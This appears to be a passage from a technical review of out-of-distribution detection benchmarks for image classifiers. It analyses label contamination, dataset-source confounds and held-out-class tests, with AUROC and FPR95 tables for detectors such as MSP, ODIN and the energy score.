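Consider a detector that separates the two sources perfectly but is blind to class within Tiny-ImageNet. Before relabelling, its AUROC is 100%. Afterwards there are 11,207 inliers, of which 10,000 come from CIFAR-10. The detector ranks those correctly against every outlier and guesses on the other 1,207:

AUROC = (10,000 + 1,207/2) / 11,207 = 94.6%

To accept 95% of the inliers, the detector must accept 10,647 images. CIFAR-10 supplies 10,000 of these, so the other 647 must come from the 1,207 relabelled images, which is 53.6% of them. Since the detector can't tell the relabelled images from the outliers, it also accepts 53.6% of the outliers.

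ODIN's FPR95 of 55.0% is close to this prediction, but its AUROC of 88.8% is almost six points lower. Relabelling alone couldn't produce such a low figure, so something else must have changed as well. In the worst case, ODIN would rank every relabelled dog and cat as more unusual than every real outlier, and all its earlier errors would involve images still labelled as outliers. Its AUROC would then be 10,000/11,207 × 99.8%, or about 89.0%, which is still above the reported 88.8%.

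#### The images were also resized afresh

According to an appendix to the SC-OOD paper, the older benchmark used nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one source pixel for each output pixel and leaves coarse noise. Yang and colleagues switched to bilinear resizing, which is smoother. They also replaced Tiny-ImageNet's test images with its validation images, which have labels.

The appendix reports the results after each change. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in per cent. MCD (maximum classifier discrepancy) trains two classifiers on top of one network to respond differently to extra outlier images.

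| Version of Tiny-ImageNet | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, nearest-neighbour | 99.8 / 0.46 | 99.5 / 1.56 | 99.9 / 0.01 |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour | 97.3 / 14.3 | 95.9 / 22.8 | 93.3 / 59.1 |
| Validation images, bilinear | 88.3 / 49.9 | 90.2 / 45.6 | 89.3 / 61.5 |
| Validation images, bilinear, relabelled | 88.8 / 55.0 | 90.4 / 50.6 | 88.9 / 68.6 |

For ODIN and the energy score, the new resizing caused most of the drop in performance. ODIN's FPR95 rose by 54.5 points, of which resizing accounts for 35.6 and relabelling for 5.1. ODIN's AUROC improved by half a point with relabelling.

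The effect of switching from test to validation images is harder to explain, because the two groups should look alike. The older test files may have been resized by a slightly different program. MCD's FPR95 rose from 0.01% to 59.1% with the switch, which suggests its near-perfect score depended on some peculiarity of the original files.

Relabelling had a small effect here partly because it came after the new resizing, which had already removed much of the difference between the sources. If a detector had ODIN's AUROC of 97.3% on the grainy validation images but did not respond to class, relabelling those images would have lowered its AUROC by about five points.

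The last two rows still give some evidence of how ODIN treats content. Starting from 88.3%, a detector that ignored an image's source would have risen to 93.6% after relabelling, because many of its supposed errors would now count as correct, while one that ignored class would have fallen to 84.2%. ODIN's 88.8% is about halfway between these figures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these detectors relied on resizing noise, but not that they ignored what the images show.

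#### Other results on SC-OOD

With a ResNet-18, MSP had a mean AUROC of 89.3% across all six outlier sets, compared with 83.8% for the energy score and 82.0% for ODIN. But MSP had the worst FPR95 of the three, at 58.3%. MSP also had the highest AUROC of the three on Textures and CIFAR-100, where no image switched between in-distribution and out-of-distribution, so relabelling can't explain its lead.

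Familiar classes also cause problems when they appear among training outliers. Yang and colleagues used unlabelled Tiny-ImageNet training images for outlier exposure, which trained the network to be unsure about some images of dogs and cats, both CIFAR-10 classes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. They then grouped the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. When one CIFAR-10 class made up more than 80% of a cluster, they gave that class's label to the unlabelled images in it. This reduced the mean FPR95 from 50.5% to 40.9% and restored about half a point of accuracy.

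### Familiar objects in ImageNet's outlier sets

ImageNet-1K has so many classes that photographs containing none of them are hard to find. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each commonly used outlier set. It counted an image as an inlier if any ImageNet-1K object was visible, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

Some of the overlap comes from whole categories. The Places set has a category called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet-1K has a class called "hay". Other overlaps are accidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate under a table knife.

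The table compares their counts with the formula for a perfect judge of content. The last column gives the best AUROC that Rozumnyi and colleagues got on each set with their 21 detectors and EVA02-L. Species contains photographs of living things from iNaturalist. ImageNet-O and the sets listed from SSB-easy to 360OpenSet use other classes from ImageNet's wider collections.

| Outlier set | Images with an ImageNet-1K class (%) | AUROC of a perfect judge (%) | Best AUROC on EVA02-L (%) |
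|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 70.3 | 94.6 |
| Species | 57.0 | 71.5 | 88.4 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 73.3 | 92.1 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 | 92.7 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 86.6 | 97.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 89.9 | 95.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

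On ten of the eleven sets, a real detector scores higher than the perfect judge. The gaps in the last two rows are close to what sampling error could produce, but the gap on Places is 24 points. To reach 94.6% overall on Places, the detector would need an AUROC of at least 91% at separating the familiar Places images from ImageNet's own images, even if it ranked every real outlier perfectly.

This doesn't prove that the detector responds to the source dataset. The object is usually the main subject of an ImageNet photograph, whereas a familiar object in Places may be a small pole beside a road. A detector could reasonably flag such a picture as unusual. But whether it responds to the small object or to the source, its score on Places is poor evidence that it recognises new classes.

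#### Effects of removing familiar images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also show how a better network can get a worse score. Their vision transformer recognised the oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the photograph as in-distribution, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

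Removing the familiar images from Places lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score. Doing the same for Species lowered it by 25.6 and 33.2 points, respectively. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much more often the detectors accepted familiar images. If removing 59.5% of a set lowers the acceptance rate by 19.6 points, the removed images must have had an acceptance rate about 33 points higher than the rest (19.6/0.595). For the Mahalanobis score, the difference is about 44 points. So both detectors responded to familiar content, even though much of it was in the background.

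#### Honeycombs and zebra stripes

Textures has 47 categories of pattern, and several overlap with ImageNet-1K classes. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) point out that "honeycombed" overlaps with honeycomb, "cobwebbed" with spider web, and "striped" with zebra and tiger. They kept all the images to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

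They then looked at the errors on these categories. The energy score accepted 108 honeycombed images, all of which the benchmark counts as mistakes, while their own method accepted 20. Some of those 20 show actual honeycombs. Many of the other honeycombed images are artificial patterns, which a detector is right to reject, so part of the improvement is real, but the total number of errors can't show how large that part is.

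*ViM* (2022), which introduced the detector of that name, removed four categories from Textures that overlap with ImageNet-1K. These categories contain only about 9% of the images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ImageNet-1K objects in 20.0% of the remaining images.

### Checking images one by one

Removing categories by name is quick but unreliable. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute some of the contamination in test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K to the gaps in WordNet that ImageNet-OOD's rules were designed to work around. For instance, "alley cat" is neither above nor below ImageNet-1K's cat classes in WordNet's hierarchy.

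*ViM* argued for inspecting every image and introduced OpenImage-O, which has 17,632 images chosen from the 125,436 in the OpenImages test set. Labellers compared each image with the ten ImageNet-1K classes that a classifier ranked highest, and at least two people had to agree that none fitted. Checking ten classes instead of 1,000 makes the work feasible, but labellers can miss objects whose classes are outside the classifier's top ten. That may explain some of the 4.9% contamination that remained.

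*ViM* presents it as another advantage that OpenImages was collected without a fixed list of classes, because outlier sets with a narrow theme are easier to "hack". On Textures, the best of nine detectors beat the group's average AUROC by 10.5 points, compared with 5.6 on OpenImage-O.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a stricter set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species and seven from the food photo dataset Food-101. The three researchers inspected every image themselves, using a transformer's top five predictions as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed an image if an object from any of those classes was even partly visible or if they weren't sure.

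They were equally strict about the meaning of each class. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one of the ImageNet-1K class's keywords is "orangutan", even though the class definition names the Bornean orangutan, a different species. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion, which has visible ears.

#### How the rankings changed

With a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM was the best detector on the older test sets. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score was best, with a mean FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 32.6% for ViM and 51.9% for MSP. Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class, rose from sixth to second place.

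The ranking of networks changed too. With MSP, transformers pretrained with CLIP performed best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt network beat them on NINCO.

These changes could come from NINCO's different classes as well as its clean labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues separately tested cleaned samples from eleven older sets. Results varied between sets, but the overall conclusions about detectors and networks were similar to those from NINCO.

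Classes also differ in difficulty, even when their labels are clean. The best combination of network and detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seal images, often confusing the animals with sea lions, and 84% of doughnut images, confusing the doughnuts with bagels. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K correctly identified 92% of the fur seal images, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart.

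A detector can do well on such photographs and still fail on very simple images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 synthetic tests. A ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score classified every plain black, white and grey image as an inlier, even though a broken camera could easily produce such an image.

#### Choosing cleaner test sets

Researchers have started to avoid the most contaminated sets. Adaloglou and colleagues cite the overlap of nearly 60% in Places and instead use NINCO, ImageNet-OOD, OpenImage-O, the iNaturalist plants, ImageNet-O and the reduced version of Textures. These sets are clearly better, but about a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O and the reduced Textures still show ImageNet-1K classes.

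Errors also occur in the other direction, such as the 655 mislabelled ImageNet-1K validation images that Rozumnyi and colleagues used as outliers. These are only 1.3% of the validation set, so they should have little effect on AUROC.

### When the inliers are scenes

Deciding what counts as familiar is harder when the inliers are scenes and the outliers are objects. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) used a network trained on Places365 and took outliers from ImageNet. They argue that "bedroom" is a correct prediction for a picture of a bed, although a benchmark that sorts by dataset would count the picture as an outlier.

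Removing the classes that the two datasets share eliminated only 32 of ImageNet's 1,000. Sorting by the distance between class names in WordNet moved 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes to the inlier side, depending on the threshold, but these distances don't capture the relation between a scene and the objects usually found in it. Sorting by hand counted 356 classes as familiar.

For the hand-sorted version, they also added SUN397, another scene collection, and split its classes between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets to separate a change of class from a change of source. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. OODL fits a separate one-class detector to features from inside the network.

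| Outliers for a Places365 network | MSP | Max-Logit | ODIN | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.8 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet without shared classes | 64.4 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, 140 classes moved by WordNet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet and SUN397, sorted by hand | 69.6 | 75.9 | 72.4 | 67.5 |

OODL ranked first of the four in every row except the final one, where it ranked last. It may have relied more on differences between the datasets than the others did. But SUN397 supplies 63% of the inliers in that version, so adding it could have changed the ranking even without the new labels. The scores pool images from all the sources, so they don't separate the effect of adding SUN397 from the effect of the new labels.

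Recalcati and colleagues also warn that their labels may make the network look better than it is. They counted some animals as familiar because the animals go with scenes such as kennels. The network tends to label dogs "kennel" or "veterinarian's office" wherever they are, so a confident mistake about a dog in another setting can count in its favour. Sorting by class can't fix this, since two photographs of the same kind of dog may show different scenes.

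### Differences of source that remain

Accurate labels don't make the images come from the same source. Suppose that a detector recognises only whether an image comes from a particular dataset. If that dataset supplies a share a of the outliers and a share b of the inliers, the detector's AUROC is

AUROC = ½ (1 + a − b)

This falls to 50% only when the two shares are equal. For the relabelled Tiny-ImageNet test, a is 100% and b is 1,207/11,207, or 10.8%, which gives the 94.6% calculated earlier.

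In the hand-sorted scene benchmark, ImageNet supplies 89.8% of the outliers and 12.0% of the inliers. Although the labels are based on content, a detector that only recognised ImageNet images would therefore reach 88.9%, compared with 75.9% for the best method in the table.

NINCO deletes familiar images instead of moving them to the inlier side, so a is 100% and b is zero. A detector that recognised ImageNet-1K's validation images by their source alone would get a perfect score. Source and subject are also closely linked within NINCO, since many of its animal images come from iNaturalist and many of its food images come from Food-101.

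Rozumnyi and colleagues raise the same objection to NINCO as to ImageNet-OOD. With EVA02-L and the best detector for each set, they report an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, 12.2% on the cleaned samples from older sets, and 65.0% on the 655 outliers from ImageNet-1K's own validation set. More than half of those outliers show something closely related to the class they were originally labelled as, so similar classes may explain the large gap as much as the shared source does.

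## Drawing outliers from the same source as the inliers

Some of a dataset's own classes can be held out during training and used as the outliers. This is a more direct fix than relabelling images from a second dataset, which still carry that dataset's artefacts. For example, a network trained on nine of CIFAR-10's classes has to flag images of the tenth, which came from the same pool of web images and were resized the same way. Because the inliers and outliers share a collection process, the main difference left between them is class.

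Researchers in open-set recognition have long drawn inliers and outliers from the same dataset. OpenOOD, by Yang and colleagues, includes four such tests. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests each use six classes as inliers and the other four as outliers. The CIFAR-100 test splits its classes evenly between the two, and the Tiny-ImageNet test uses 20 classes as inliers and 180 as outliers.

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest response in each of its four blocks of layers. The early blocks, which mostly pick up edges and texture, responded to the other six classes much as they did to new images of the familiar four. Differences appeared only in the later blocks. SVHN images, by contrast, produced very different responses in the early blocks. These results are consistent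 with the split removing most low-level differences, and with the near-chance result of Ahmed and Courville's pixel mixture on held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

### Holding out each class in turn

Ahmed and Courville assume that the outliers that matter in practice are new kinds of thing, that they are rare, and that nobody has examples of them in advance. They train a separate network for each class they hold out. They prefer average precision to AUROC because AUROC can be high even when false alarms far outnumber the few real outliers.

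Repeating the test with each class held out in turn prevents any one giveaway setting, such as the hands in photographs of ringneck snakes, from determining the result. It also averages out large differences in difficulty between classes. On CIFAR-10, MSP's average precision ranged from 14.1% with cars held out to 49.1% with deer held out.

Many applications need finer distinctions than deer versus trucks, such as detecting a new species when identifying wildlife or a new strain in a microbiology lab. Ahmed and Courville therefore built five subsets of related ImageNet classes, with about 1,300 training images and 50 test images per class. The table gives average precision as a percentage, averaged over the classes in each subset.

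| Subset | Classes | Test images | Chance | MSP | ODIN | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 600 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 85.1 |
| Cars | 10 | 500 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 77.2 |
| Snakes | 9 | 450 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 69.7 |
| Spiders | 6 | 300 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 68.4 |
| Fungi | 6 | 300 | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 88.2 |

These scores are hard to compare directly because their chance levels differ. MSP scores about the same on cars and spiders, but that is 2.2 times chance for cars and only 1.3 times chance for spiders. With the spider *Argiope aurantia* held out, MSP scored 13.0%, which is below chance, so the network's confidence tended to be at least as high for this unknown spider as for the species it was trained on.

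Ahmed and Courville also tried to make networks learn more about object shape by training them to predict an image's rotation as well as its class. On CIFAR-10, this raised MSP's mean average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%, and from 38.1% to 53.1% with cats held out. On the ImageNet subsets, the gain was at most 1.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

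Vaze and colleagues introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark in 2022 to provide larger tests with controlled difficulty. One part divides the 200 species in CUB, a set of bird photographs, into known and unknown species. It then sorts the unknown species into easy and hard groups by how closely their visual attributes, such as beak shape, match those of the known ones. Two other parts are built similarly from car models and aircraft. The ImageNet part keeps all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as inliers, takes its outliers from ImageNet-21K, and sets their difficulty by distance in the WordNet tree.

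Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training a network on this benchmark and on six ordinary CIFAR-10 pairs. ARPL+CS, a method from open-set recognition, learns reference points that lie far from each known class. Outlier exposure used 300,000 random web images as outliers in the CIFAR-10 tests and scenes from Places in the larger tests. All figures are AUROCs in per cent for the Max-Logit score, and the easy group's figure comes before the hard group's.

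| Training | Six CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 95.1 | 79.9 / 74.6 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.6 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 |

Outlier exposure is clearly the best method on the CIFAR-10 pairs, but it does worse than ordinary training on birds, cars and aircraft. Replacing Places with 15 million Flickr images lowered its performance further, to 75.2% on the easy birds. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training outliers. They found that the training images most similar to outliers from Textures and Places365 were among the 300,000 random images, but this pattern did not hold consistently in the larger tests. They also found that AUROC fell as the distance between training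 outliers and test outliers grew.

The ImageNet part, where outlier exposure still leads, is the least reliable. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in more than 40% of the images in both its groups. The bird photographs should be less affected, because a picture of one species rarely shows another.

The ranking of detector scores also changes. The next table compares results for ordinary ResNet-50s on new classes and on familiar ImageNet classes in an unfamiliar style, which also count as outliers here.

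| Score | Restyled objects (ImageNet-R) | New ImageNet classes, easy / hard | New birds, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5 | 80.2 / 75.0 | 88.1 / 79.4 |
| Max-Logit | 86.7 | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
| Energy | 87.0 | 79.8 / 75.0 | 88.8 / 79.1 |
| ODIN | 85.6 | 74.6 / 75.3 | 86.2 / 73.9 |

Wang and colleagues recommend Max-Logit and energy as the most dependable scores across all their tests. On new classes, however, these scores are on average no more than a tenth of a point better than MSP. They lead it by over six points only on restyled objects. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with ImageNet-OOD.

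On small images, Generalized ODIN, a version of ODIN by Hsu and colleagues that learns some of its settings, fell the most. With ordinary training, it had the best mean AUROC of eleven scores on the six CIFAR-10 pairs, at 97.2% compared with 93.4% for MSP. On four open-set tests with CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet classes as outliers, it dropped to sixth, at 86.2% compared with 88.9% for MSP. These tests also use different networks trained on fewer classes, so the change of source may not explain the whole drop.

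### Varying class and style separately

Hsu and colleagues had used DomainNet to vary class and style independently. The dataset shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and clip art. A tester can therefore measure a detector's response to new objects in familiar styles separately from its response to familiar objects in a new style.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, trained ResNet-50s to recognise 300 kinds of object in five of DomainNet's six styles. They tested each network on 50 new kinds of object in those five styles, and on the familiar kinds in the sixth. They did this three times, holding out a different style each time. In the table, KNN is the nearest-neighbour detector, and the last four columns give AUROCs in per cent.

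| Style held out | Accuracy on that style (%) | MSP, new objects | MSP, new style | KNN, new objects | KNN, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw doodles | 14.5 | 75.1 | 80.4 | 65.2 | 88.0 |
| Infographics | 21.9 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 66.8 | 82.7 |
| Clip art | 61.7 | 73.1 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 73.7 |

KNN detects a new style better than new objects every time. MSP reacts strongly to doodles and infographics, which the network mostly misclassifies, but barely to clip art, where the network's accuracy is only nine points lower than on the familiar styles. This difference between the detectors would not show up on an ordinary benchmark pair, where class and style change together.

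Long and colleagues also trained networks to classify the style instead of the object. With these networks, every detector scored between 49.3% and 52.5% on the new objects. This tests the benchmark as well as the detectors, because the scores would probably have been higher if the new objects had come in unfamiliar styles.

They explain the result with a simple model. Suppose that each training class forms a Gaussian cloud of points around a centre μ. The "semantic difference space" consists of the directions in which these centres differ:

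S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

Under mild assumptions, training a linear classifier shrinks its weights to zero in every direction in which the classes don't differ, so a shift in those directions can't change the output. Long and colleagues tested this with four classes centred at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), which differ only in the first two coordinates. They used MSP to distinguish points in the class at (2, 2, 2, 2) from two kinds of outlier. Its AUROC was 50.5% for outliers centred at (2, 2, −2, −2) and 78.4% for those centred at (0, 2, 2, 2), although the second group is much closer to the inliers.

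By the same reasoning, a network should be able to detect a new dog breed only if its training labels distinguish breeds. Long and colleagues merged 100 breeds into a single "dog" class and trained a network on that class and 99 other ImageNet classes. All 15 detectors they tried had AUROCs of 50–53% on unseen breeds. When they trained with the 100 breeds as separate classes, MSP reached 74.0%. An unseen breed is therefore a reasonable outlier for ImageNet-1K but not for CIFAR-10, which puts all dogs in one class.

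### Grading the outliers

It is often unclear whether a class is new. For example, ImageNet-21K has a class "African bush elephant", while ImageNet-1K has "African elephant". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark, IS-OOD, that grades how much each image differs from the training data instead of labelling it as an inlier or an outlier.

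The grading uses CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors. Long and colleagues rotate these vectors and treat the first half of each as content and the second as appearance. They learn the rotation from captions, because it is easy to change only a caption's noun ("a sketch of a dog" to "a sketch of a truck") or only its style. Captions with the same noun should be close together in the first half, and captions with the same style in the second. They then apply the rotation to images and measure the distance from each test image to its tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image in each half. They use the two distances to sort 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into an 8×8 grid.

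The split separates content from appearance well, but not perfectly. Using only the content half, CLIP assigned the correct ImageNet-1K class to 67.5% of images, compared with 70.1% using the full list. Using only the appearance half, it was still correct for 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

The table shows how much AUROC changes, in percentage points, with each step up the two scales. Long and colleagues made a second set of images with an image generator, using 51 styles such as papercut and stained glass, because ImageNet-21K has few images with a very unusual style.

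| Score | Real images, content | Real images, appearance | Generated images, content | Generated images, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |

On the real images, detection depends mostly on content. An unusual appearance makes outliers slightly harder to detect, perhaps because it obscures what they show. On the generated images, which have stronger styles, an unusual appearance makes outliers easier to detect with all four scores, and the Mahalanobis score responds slightly more to appearance than to content.

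Even within a single large collection, ImageNet-21K, new content and new appearance tend to occur together. Of the 43,793 images with the most unusual appearance, 38,703 also have the most unusual content, and none have the most familiar content. Long and colleagues had to leave some cells of the grid empty because too few images belonged in them. The generated set removes this imbalance by having 5,000 images in every cell, but a detector can react to traces left by the image generator.

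### Generating outliers that look familiar

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to create outliers that look like the training images but show none of the training classes. They trained an image generator with two extra goals. Its images should be close to training images according to a measure that roughly matches human judgements of visual similarity, and several classifiers should disagree about what the images show. They measured disagreement as

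I(x) = H(average prediction) − average H(individual prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a truck, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both classifiers give each answer a probability of 50%, I is zero, because they are unsure but agree.

Vision transformers were worse at detecting these outliers than those in ImageNet-O, an existing outlier set for ImageNet. With the entropy of its predictions as the score, the best transformer's AUROC fell from 91.4% on ImageNet-O to 84.7%. The four transformers ranked in the same order on both sets, and model rankings were also broadly the same on the smaller datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that evaluating detection might not require a separate outlier dataset.

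That conclusion assumes that the conventional benchmarks rank models correctly, which is doubtful if those benchmarks contain confounds. Many of the images are also strange arrangements of patches from a training class, such as parts of an animal that don't form a whole one. They can test whether a network relies on local texture and ignores how the parts fit together, but they are a weaker test of how it would handle a real object of a new class.

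### Measuring whether a benchmark can be solved

Long and colleagues propose an audit called the OOD Separability Probe. They freeze a network trained on the inliers, then train a linear classifier on its features to separate half of the outlier set from an equal number of inliers from ImageNet-1K. The probe's AUROC measures how well the features can separate the two groups given examples of both. A low value suggests that the network may not be able to detect the outliers at all. The table compares the probe with MSP and the best of ten detectors, all using a ResNet-50.

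| Outlier set | MSP | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| NINCO | 80.2 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.7 | 88.5 | 96.4 |
| SSB-hard | 72.1 | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.8 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 78.6 | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| Textures | 82.5 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 88.3 | 97.9 | 99.8 |

Long and colleagues conclude that Textures and the iNaturalist plants are now so easy that they serve mainly as basic checks. They consider SSB-hard, the hard ImageNet group of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, especially worth further research because detectors perform far worse on it than the probe does. They take the high values for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as a sign that training has made the network sensitive to appearance in unintended ways. Their linear theory doesn't capture this sensitivity, since it assumes that a fully trained classifier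 ignores changes in appearance.

The verdict on SSB-hard deserves some caution, because the gap of almost 20 points between the best detector and the probe doesn't show how much a detector could improve by recognising new classes. If 41.6% of the images contain a familiar object, a detector that perfectly judged whether each image contained one would score 79.2%. The best detector is already close to that at 77.2%, and the probe is far above it at 96.8%. The probe may have learned to look at the main subject and ignore familiar objects in the background, which would be legitimate. But it was also trained on thousands of labelled examples of the outlier set, and would use any signature that distinguished them from ImageNet-1K.

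The probe's low score on ImageNet-V2 fits the earlier evidence that careful re-collection leaves only a weak signature. A similar control for SSB-hard would be to train the probe to distinguish ImageNet-1K images of familiar classes from images of familiar classes found through the same searches as the outliers. If it could, source would explain part of the probe's success on SSB-hard.

### Objections to same-source tests

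Some held-out classes are so similar to inlier classes that even people can't tell them apart, and a detector shouldn't be penalised for missing them. Manual checks help most with these cases. Ahmed and Courville left out a subset of beetles because the images labelled "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" seemed to overlap, and ImageNet-OOD excludes pairs such as viola and violin. The probe can help find other cases, since a low score indicates that the features barely distinguish the classes. Grading avoids a strict cut-off between familiar and new, but it relies on CLIP to measure how similar two classes are.

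A shared source also has its own biases. Repeating the test over every class reduces the influence of any one bias, and DomainNet's design controls for style directly, but neither ensures that objects appear in similar settings. Running a trivial detector is an additional check that needs little compute. The pixel mixture's result makes simple colour differences an unlikely explanation for success on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, but it doesn't apply to the ImageNet subsets, where a fungus on a forest floor might differ in colour from one on a tree trunk.

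Small tests are a problem mainly for fine-grained classes. By a common approximation, an AUROC near 60% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with the spider subset's 50 outliers and 250 inliers, and about 1 point with the CIFAR-10 test's 1,000 outliers and 9,000 inliers. Averaging over the six spider classes would reduce the spider subset's standard error to roughly 2 points if the errors were independent. Testing two detectors on the same images also makes their difference less noisy than either score alone. Still, Ahmed and Courville's differences of a point or two between MSP and ODIN are too small to show which is better on most of the subsets.

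Larger splits reduce this noise. ImageNet-X, Noda and colleagues' even split of ImageNet-1K's classes, has 25,000 validation images available for each side. But it is a single division of the classes, so Ahmed and Courville's argument for repeated tests applies to it too. Repeating the test with other divisions would be easy for CLIP-based detectors that need no training, since changing the familiar classes only means changing a list of names.

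## Should a detector react to changed appearance?

The repairs described so far assume that a detector should find new classes and ignore changes in appearance. On that assumption, a difference in blur, colour or style between inliers and outliers is a confound. But a hospital that wants to know when a scanner starts producing blurred images needs a detector that reacts to blur. Researchers disagree about which aim outlier detection should have, and a benchmark that suits one aim can be misleading for another.

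### The task decides which changes matter

Ahmed and Courville argue that what counts as an outlier depends on what the model is for. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is unusual for a model that classifies scenes, but a model that recognises objects should still recognise the bed. In their view, wanting an object classifier to be less certain in unfamiliar surroundings means wanting a biased classifier. They want models to be robust to changes irrelevant to the task, such as a different camera or stronger image compression, and detectors to flag only relevant changes.

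This principle sometimes favours reacting to appearance. If the task is to check whether a camera is in focus, the relevant factor is blur rather than the object in the picture.

### Adding changed images to the inliers

Zhang and colleagues test this kind of robustness in OpenOOD v1.5. Their "full-spectrum" protocol keeps the usual outlier sets but adds images of familiar classes with a changed appearance to the inliers. For ImageNet-1K, it supplements the 45,000 ordinary test images with 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the 30,000 restyled images of ImageNet-R and the 10,000 re-collected images of ImageNet-V2. The corrupted images cover 15 types of damage at five severity levels. A detector therefore scores lower if it ranks a drawing of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class.

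Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a detector that flags familiar objects because their appearance has changed. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something unknown. Second, if a system refuses to classify every flagged image, an oversensitive detector keeps the classifier from labelling changed images it could handle.

The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the last layer, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored template for each class.

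| Detector | Near outliers, standard | Near outliers, full-spectrum | Far outliers, standard | Far outliers, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

On near outliers, most detectors lost more than 10 points. Huang and Li's MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups during training, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on distorted copies of the images also helped. One such method, AugMix, raised SHE's full-spectrum result on near outliers from 61.2% to 69.7%.

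Detectors do much worse on the changed images than their overall scores suggest. AUROC is an average over inliers, so MSP's 60.8% combines 76.0% on the 45,000 ordinary images with about 47% on the 50,000 changed ones. MSP therefore ranks changed images of familiar classes as slightly more unusual than photographs of new classes. The same calculation gives MOS about 60% on the changed images.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% on the combined inliers, which implies about 35% on the changed images. The protocol thus rewards a detector for accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong. The second argument for the protocol doesn't apply to those images, because rejecting them loses no correct predictions.

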